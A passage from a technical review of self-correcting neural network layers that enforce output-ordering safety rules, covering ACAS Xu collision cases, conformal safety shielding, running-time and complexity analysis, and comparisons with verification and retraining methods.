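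The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the replays confirmed that the original networks also led to collisions. In one case, the aircraft was flying at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1113. The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the slow aircraft could not get clear. In another, a fast intruder approached from behind an aircraft that was flying at 114 feet per second and was already clear of the intruder's path. The system turned the aircraft back into that path, and the distance between the two fell to about 254 feet.

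An SC-Layer enforcing the three ACAS Xu rules whose numbers appear here would not have changed the course of either flight or prevented these collisions, because none of the rules applied at any moment. Property 2 applies only if one's own aircraft flies at 1145 feet per second or more, and property 3 only at 980 or more. Property 5 applies only if the intruder flies at 400 feet per second or less.

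Bak and Tran did prove that, under their assumptions, the system is safe in a narrower case, with rounded inputs and its own aircraft flying at 1000 to 1200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. At 964 feet per second, they again found a collision in the original system. Random testing would be a poor substitute for their backward search. On average, 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude contained only about 17 collisions, and in none of those collisions was the system's own aircraft flying as fast as in the most extreme cases the backward search found.

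The same method could analyse an SC-Net, because it only has to run the controller, whatever its layers. A new analysis would be needed, though, because the SC-Layer changes some advisories and each change alters the rest of the flight. A closed-loop proof for the original networks would therefore not automatically apply to the SC-Net.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, also correct a network while it runs, but towards known answers. They test the network at every grid point of the table it is meant to reproduce, and store the points it gets wrong in a small lookup table. On average the network correctly reproduces 99.65 per cent of the points in a simplified horizontal system and 97.77 per cent in a vertical one, and the lookup table handles the rest. The combination always agrees with the original table on the grid, so it would also reproduce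 any collision that the original table causes. Christensen and colleagues note that earlier researchers proved closed-loop avoidance for these simplified systems, but the horizontal one fixes both aircraft's speeds, and a full ACAS Xu would have about 10,000 times as many states.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) comes closest to linking rules with collision avoidance. It builds on an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had proved safe, which specifies which vertical manoeuvres are permissible in each situation. With that proof, an analyst can check the network against the envelope without analysing the flight dynamics again, and the result holds for unlimited time.

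An envelope of this kind could supply rules for an SC-Layer. If a program can compute the permissible advisories in each state, then requiring one of them to rank first is a safe-ordering constraint. If at least one advisory is always permissible, the proof would also apply to an SC-Net that enforced this constraint, within the model of flight that the proof assumes. This combination is a suggestion based on the two works, and neither tests it.

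### Conditions that a program cannot read from the input

A program can test the ACAS Xu preconditions by comparing numbers, since the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. If the input is a camera image, testing the precondition of a rule such as "a car must not choose 'proceed' if a pedestrian is ahead" requires a formula over pixel values that separates images with a pedestrian from those without one. Nobody can write down such a formula, because clothing, posture, lighting and partial obstruction all change the pixels.

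An engineer could use a trained pedestrian detector as the precondition. This would satisfy Definition 1, because the detector always returns yes or no. But the rule would then depend on the detector's output, not on whether a pedestrian is present. If the detector misses someone, the precondition is false, so the layer does nothing and the car keeps driving, even though Theorem 5 still holds.

Ravi Mangal, who co-wrote the SC-Net paper, writes in *Research Statement* that specifications of safe behaviour are "hard to state for DNNs in isolation" because deep neural networks (DNNs) learn from data. Such specifications are easier to state for a whole system, where "the aircraft stays on the taxiway" has a clear meaning. Mangal adds that whole systems are difficult to analyse because their surroundings are hard to model mathematically.

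Mangal and Păsăreanu later worked on this problem with other colleagues in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025), which considers an aircraft that estimates its position on a taxiway from camera images. They make the perception network return a set of possible positions, without modeling how a position produces an image. To set the size of the set, they use conformal prediction, a statistical method that relies on test examples with known answers. For a new image from the same distribution as those examples, the set contains the true position with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where the designer chooses $\alpha$.

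A second component, the shield, determines which actions are allowed. For each state and action, it computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps if all later actions are chosen to minimize that probability. It allows the action if this probability is at most a threshold $\lambda$. Given a set of possible states, it allows only the actions allowed in all of them.

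Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound for systems with perfect perception. If the system starts safely and never runs out of allowed actions, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $n'$ steps is at most

$$1 - (1-\lambda)^{n'}.$$

This bound weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the strictest threshold in the experiments, the bound is 41 per cent after five steps and 96 per cent after thirty. Keeping it below 1 per cent for thirty steps would require a $\lambda$ of about 0.0003.

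Scarbro and colleagues have not yet proved a guarantee for imperfect perception. They want each allowed action to meet the threshold with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This would follow if the calibration images came from the same distribution as the images the shielded system sees, but the shield changes where the system goes and therefore what it sees. They propose repeatedly collecting new images with the shield in place and recalibrating, but leave this to future work.

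They tested the method with a simulated wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. They collected 5500 images, divided the robot's position and heading into 15 states, and computed the probability of failure over up to 30 steps. Compared with a shield that used a single estimate, the new method generally made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. However, a run could now also end because the robot got stuck, which happened when no single action was allowed for every state in the set. With sets that contained the true state 95 per cent of the time, the robot got stuck rarely enough that it completed more runs than with the single estimate. At 99 and 99.5 per cent, the sets were larger, and the robot got stuck so often that it completed fewer.

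An SC-Layer could use such sets too, by enforcing every rule whose precondition holds in at least one of the possible states. Whenever the set contained the true state, the layer would enforce every rule that really applied. The drawback would be the same as for the robot. A larger set activates more rules, and the SC-Net has to abstain whenever no order of the classes satisfies all of them.

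## What the method costs and what the experiments show

Adding an SC-Layer requires no extra training and, by the accuracy-preservation theorem, does not reduce accuracy if the rules always allow the correct class to come first. The remaining drawback is added running time, which Leino and colleagues measured using a TensorFlow implementation on a desktop computer with one 24 GB NVIDIA TITAN RTX graphics processor.

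### Running time

The last column of the table is derived from the two before it. Some of its entries are ranges because "a 6× increase" could mean that the SC-Net takes six times as long as the original network, or that the layer alone does.

| Test | Network | Time added per input | Reported increase | Implied time of the network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Six hidden layers of 50 neurons | 0.26 ms | Under 8× | Over 0.03 ms |
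| Collision Detection | Small, two outputs | 0.58 ms | Under 3× | Over 0.19 ms |
| CIFAR-100, small network | About 1 million parameters | 0.77 ms | About 12× | 0.06–0.07 ms |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | About 24 million parameters | 0.82 ms | About 6× | 0.14–0.16 ms |
| Synthetic data | Fully connected | 0.27 ms | About 10× | About 0.03 ms |

In the two CIFAR-100 rows, the time the layer adds hardly depends on the size of the network. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has about 24 times as many parameters as the small network, but the layer adds only 0.05 ms more to its running time than to the small network's. The layer doesn't use the network's internals, so it does the same work for any network with the same classes and rules. The relative increase in running time is therefore largest for small, fast networks.

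All these times are averages per input, so what they mean for an aircraft depends on how many inputs the processor handled at once. Graphics processors work most efficiently on large batches. If correcting 100 outputs together takes 26 ms, the average is 0.26 ms, but a single output might still take almost 26 ms. Leino and colleagues don't give a batch size in their description of the set-up or in the README of their published code, cmu-transparency's *self-correcting-networks*.

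The reported times are probably averages over batches of many images, so the delay for a single input is probably longer. ResNet-50 has about 50 convolutions, and with the normalisation and activation steps between them it performs roughly 150 operations in sequence. If one image took 0.16 ms, each operation would have about a microsecond, but a graphics processor usually needs several microseconds just to start one.

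The delay may not matter much for ACAS Xu. Bak and Tran's analysis assumes one advisory per second, so even a delay of 26 ms, a hundred times the reported average, would take up less than 3 per cent of the interval. But an aircraft's certified computer is much slower than a TITAN RTX, and its designers need to know the longest possible delay, not just the average.

### How the cost grows

Leino and colleagues also give a formula for the worst case. Let $m$ be the number of classes, $\alpha$ the number of rules, and $p_i$ the number of disjuncts in rule $i$ once its postcondition is written as an "or" of "and" groups. The running time is then

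$$O\Big(\log m \cdot \prod_{i=1}^{\alpha} p_i \;+\; m \log m\Big)$$

The product is the largest number of disjuncts the layer might have to examine. Testing each one for a cycle takes about $\log m$ steps, each of which squares the longest-path matrix. The $m \log m$ term is for sorting the classes.

The formula counts a whole matrix operation as one step, however large the matrix. This is reasonable for small matrices, which a graphics processor handles in parallel, but it hides most of the arithmetic. Squaring an $m \times m$ matrix in this way takes $m^3$ additions, each followed by a comparison, so one cycle test takes about $m^3 \log_2 m$ such operations. The paper does not give this count, but it follows from the algorithm:

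| Classes | Squarings | Operations per disjunct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 375 |
| 100 | 7 | 7 million |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 billion |

From 5 to 100 classes, the amount of arithmetic grows almost 19,000-fold, but the measured time only triples, from 0.26 ms to about 0.8 ms. At these sizes, fixed overhead takes up most of the time, so counting a matrix operation as one step is a fair approximation. That approximation is unlikely to hold at 1,000 classes, the number in the best-known image-recognition benchmark, where the amount of arithmetic is another 1,400 times larger. If time grew in proportion to the arithmetic beyond 100 classes, each input would take about a second. Memory could run out first, because a simple implementation that stores all $m^3$ sums before taking the maxima would need 4 GB for each input.

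An engineer could avoid most of this work by computing each longest-path matrix once, before the network is in use, because the matrix depends on the disjunct and not on the logits. The CIFAR-100 rules would need only 20 stored matrices, one per superclass. For each input, the layer would only have to look up the right matrix, find the lowest logit among each class and its ancestors, and sort. Storing matrices works less well when many rules can apply together, because each combination of their disjuncts has its own matrix.

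The number of combinations also determines the worst-case running time. Ten rules with four disjuncts each give $4^{10}$, or about a million, combinations, and twenty such rules give about a trillion. The layer usually stops long before the end of the list. But if no combination can keep the network's top class, the first of the layer's two passes must check the whole list. In the published algorithm, the slowest inputs are therefore those on which the layer must change the prediction or abstain.

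A better search procedure probably cannot avoid this growth in every case, because deciding whether any order satisfies a set of "and" and "or" requirements is NP-complete. That puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a program can check quickly. Any logical formula made of true-or-false variables translates into such requirements if each variable gets its own pair of classes, with one order of the pair standing for "true" and the other for "false". A clause such as "A or not B or C" then becomes an "or" of three order literals. Since no two pairs share a class, every assignment of truth values corresponds to some order of the classes. A program that could always find a permitted order quickly could therefore solve any such formula quickly.

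ACAS Xu is far from the worst case. For a network subject to properties 2, 3 and 4, the product in the formula is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, but the three properties apply in separate situations, so the layer never has to handle more than four disjuncts at a time. With five classes, a program could also try all 120 orders, however many rules there were.

Leino and colleagues looked for the worst case using randomly generated data and rules. They varied the number of rules, the number of disjuncts per rule and the number of classes, and only the number of classes noticeably affected the running time. This is good evidence about typical rules but weak evidence about rules that conflict in most of their combinations, because random generation is unlikely to produce them.

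The formula also omits the time needed to test the preconditions. This may explain why Collision Detection took more than twice as long as ACAS Xu, even though it has only two classes. Each of Collision Detection's 500 rules has a single disjunct, so the product in the formula is 1, but the layer must still compare each input with all 500 regions to find out which rules apply.

### Safety and accuracy

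Leino and colleagues compared SC-Nets with ART, a 2020 method that trains a network to obey the rules instead of correcting its outputs. ART adds a term to the training loss that measures how far the network is from satisfying the rules. If the term reaches zero, the network provably obeys them, but training may never reduce it to zero. ART accepts any rule made of linear inequalities, so unlike the SC-Layer, it can limit the size of a score.

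| Test | Method | Result for safety | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 36 unsafe networks | Original | 0 of 36 safe | 100.0% |
| | ART | 36 of 36 | 94.4% |
| | SC-Net | 36 of 36 | 100.0% |
| ACAS Xu, 9 safe networks | Original | 9 of 9 safe | 100.0% |
| | ART | 9 of 9 | 94.3% |
| | SC-Net | 9 of 9 | 100.0% |
| Collision Detection | Original | 328 of 500 rules certified | 99.9% |
| | ART | 481 of 500 | 96.8% |
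| | SC-Net | 500 of 500 | 99.9% |

The perfect safety results for SC-Nets come from the theorem rather than testing, so Leino and colleagues only had to confirm that the rules never conflict.

The accuracy figures for ACAS Xu measure agreement with the original network. The original training data is not public, so the test used 5,000 random points for each network and treated the original network's answers as correct, which gives the original a score of 100 per cent by definition. An SC-Net departs from the original only when a rule requires it, while ART changes the weights and can alter the answer anywhere. ART's networks score lower because they give different advice on about 6 per cent of the points, but this does not show that their advice is worse. Networks of this kind reproduce the table imperfectly, so a network that disagrees with the original could be closer to the table on some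 points.

The test also gave the SC-Layer little opportunity to lose accuracy. No rule forced it to change the top class on any test point, although Katz and colleagues had shown that such points exist. Property 8, for example, allows only "clear of conflict" or "weak left", so correcting a violation always changes the advice. If 5,000 random points include no such violation, violations probably make up less than 0.06 per cent of that network's input space.

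Some rules cover so little of the input space that random points will almost never test them. Property 3 covers only 300 feet of the 60,760-foot distance range and narrow bands of two angles. If the test points are spread evenly over the whole input space, about one in 1.6 million will fall within these three limits, and the limits on speed exclude most of those. The 45 test sets together contain only 225,000 points.

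The count of 36 unsafe networks needs careful interpretation because 35 of them violate Property 2, and Katz and colleagues later accepted violations of that property. Correcting such a violation never requires changing the network's advice, because only the lower ranks have to change. For this property, transparency therefore guarantees unchanged accuracy without a test.

In Collision Detection, a network predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. Each of the 500 rules requires local robustness in a small region around a chosen point. No test point broke a rule, so the SC-Net gave the same answers as the original network on all of them. The test therefore does not show whether corrections would raise or lower accuracy, though with only two classes, every correction would have reversed the answer. Each rule uses the network's own answer at the chosen point as the standard,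 so if that answer is wrong, the layer spreads the error to the whole region.

The layer had to correct outputs much more often on CIFAR-100, where the original network broke the superclass rules on about 98 per cent of inputs. Its time of about 0.8 ms therefore includes rearranging almost every output. Violations were so common because ordinary training gives a network no reason to rank all five kinds of tree above every other class when it sees a maple. The corrections could not lower top-class accuracy, since the rule always permits the network's first choice.

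These experiments support the claim that the layer is fast on a desktop graphics processor. They give almost no evidence about how good the advice is when the layer changes the network's output, because it never changed the output on a test point in ACAS Xu or Collision Detection, and never needed to on CIFAR-100.

### Verifying or retraining the network instead

An engineer who can prove that a network obeys a rule does not need to enforce that rule while the network runs. Solvers have improved since 2017, and researchers compare them every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools, with α,β-CROWN in first place, and ACAS Xu is still among the benchmarks. The organisers allow at most six hours in total for all the problems in a benchmark. An engineer needs to complete a proof only once,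 before deployment, and it adds nothing to the network's running time.

A solver cannot repair a network that breaks a rule, so it combines well with the SC-Layer. An engineer could first try to prove each rule, then use the SC-Layer to enforce only the rules that the solver disproves or cannot decide. For example, on the networks for which Katz and colleagues proved property 3, a layer enforcing that property would never change the output. The engineer would have to run the solver again after any retraining.

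The layer also avoids a rounding problem. Many solvers treat the network's numbers as exact reals, but a computer rounds them. As Ladner and colleagues explain, an input very close to the boundary of a property may therefore count as a violation in one computing environment and not in another. The competition checks every reported violation in one fixed environment and does not penalise a tool if the outputs miss the boundary by at most $10^{-4}$. The SC-Layer compares the logits that the network produced on the machine in use, so such differences cannot invalidate its check.

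When verification fails, one option is to retrain the network. *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (Wei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that alternates between training and verification. The verifier looks for inputs on which the network breaks a rule, and the system adds them to the training data with correct labels and trains again. It produced verified networks for five applications in computer systems, with accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks. The process can be slow. In one test, on a small network that predicts where a record lies in a database, it took four hours, while an alternative that penalised violations in the loss had not finished after 24 hours.

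Wei and colleagues chose retraining because they saw three problems with rules that override a network's output. First, some requirements do not fit into such rules. Their example is a scheduler that must never leave a job waiting forever, which no check on a single decision can ensure. This objection applies fully to the SC-Layer, which checks one output at a time. Ouroboros can also verify that an output always rises or falls with a given input. Safe-ordering constraints cannot express this requirement either, because it relates outputs for different inputs.

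Their second objection is that overrides slow the system down, which may defeat the purpose of using a network. How serious this is depends on why the network is used. A database designer who replaces a conventional index with a network to save time could not accept the three- to twelve-fold slowdowns that Leino and colleagues report. The designers of ACAS Xu, however, used a network because their table was too large for the aircraft's memory. An SC-Layer would still keep memory use low, since its rules and five-by-five matrix take up almost no space.

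The third objection is that engineers have to keep the rules consistent with the network, and may make mistakes when they update one without the other. This is less of a problem for the SC-Layer than for most overrides, because its guarantee holds for any weights. A rule such as "strong right must come first" needs no change after retraining. The Collision Detection rules do need to change, because each contains the original network's answer at a chosen point. If the retrained network gives a better answer there, the old rule will override it.

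Retraining has a drawback of its own, since fixing one fault may introduce others elsewhere. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, ReachECO, that avoids this by changing the controller only in selected regions. Earlier methods repair ordinary networks so that their outputs provably satisfy given constraints, and ReachECO extends the idea to controllers whose actions affect their later inputs. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and choose one action for each, rather than adjusting the weights of an ordinary network. Engineers can convert these controllers exactly into a digital circuit.

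ReachECO first computes, step by step, all the states the system might reach. If some of them would lead to an unsafe state, it searches for other actions that keep the system safe. If it finds none, it goes back one step and looks for an earlier change that is safe for one step longer. It then combines the changes and patches the circuit, leaving the controller's actions unchanged in all other cells. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends, though it can end without finding a repair. They also prove that any repair it returns is safe within their model of the system. They used it to repair controllers in three simulated tasks.

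Kresse and colleagues search backwards in time because blocking the last unsafe action may be too late. For example, a car may already be going too fast to avoid an obstacle by braking. An SC-Layer has the same limitation unless its rules account for later steps, but it works with any trained classifier and needs no model of how the system moves. ReachECO needs such a model and a special kind of controller, but it can find the earlier action that has to change.
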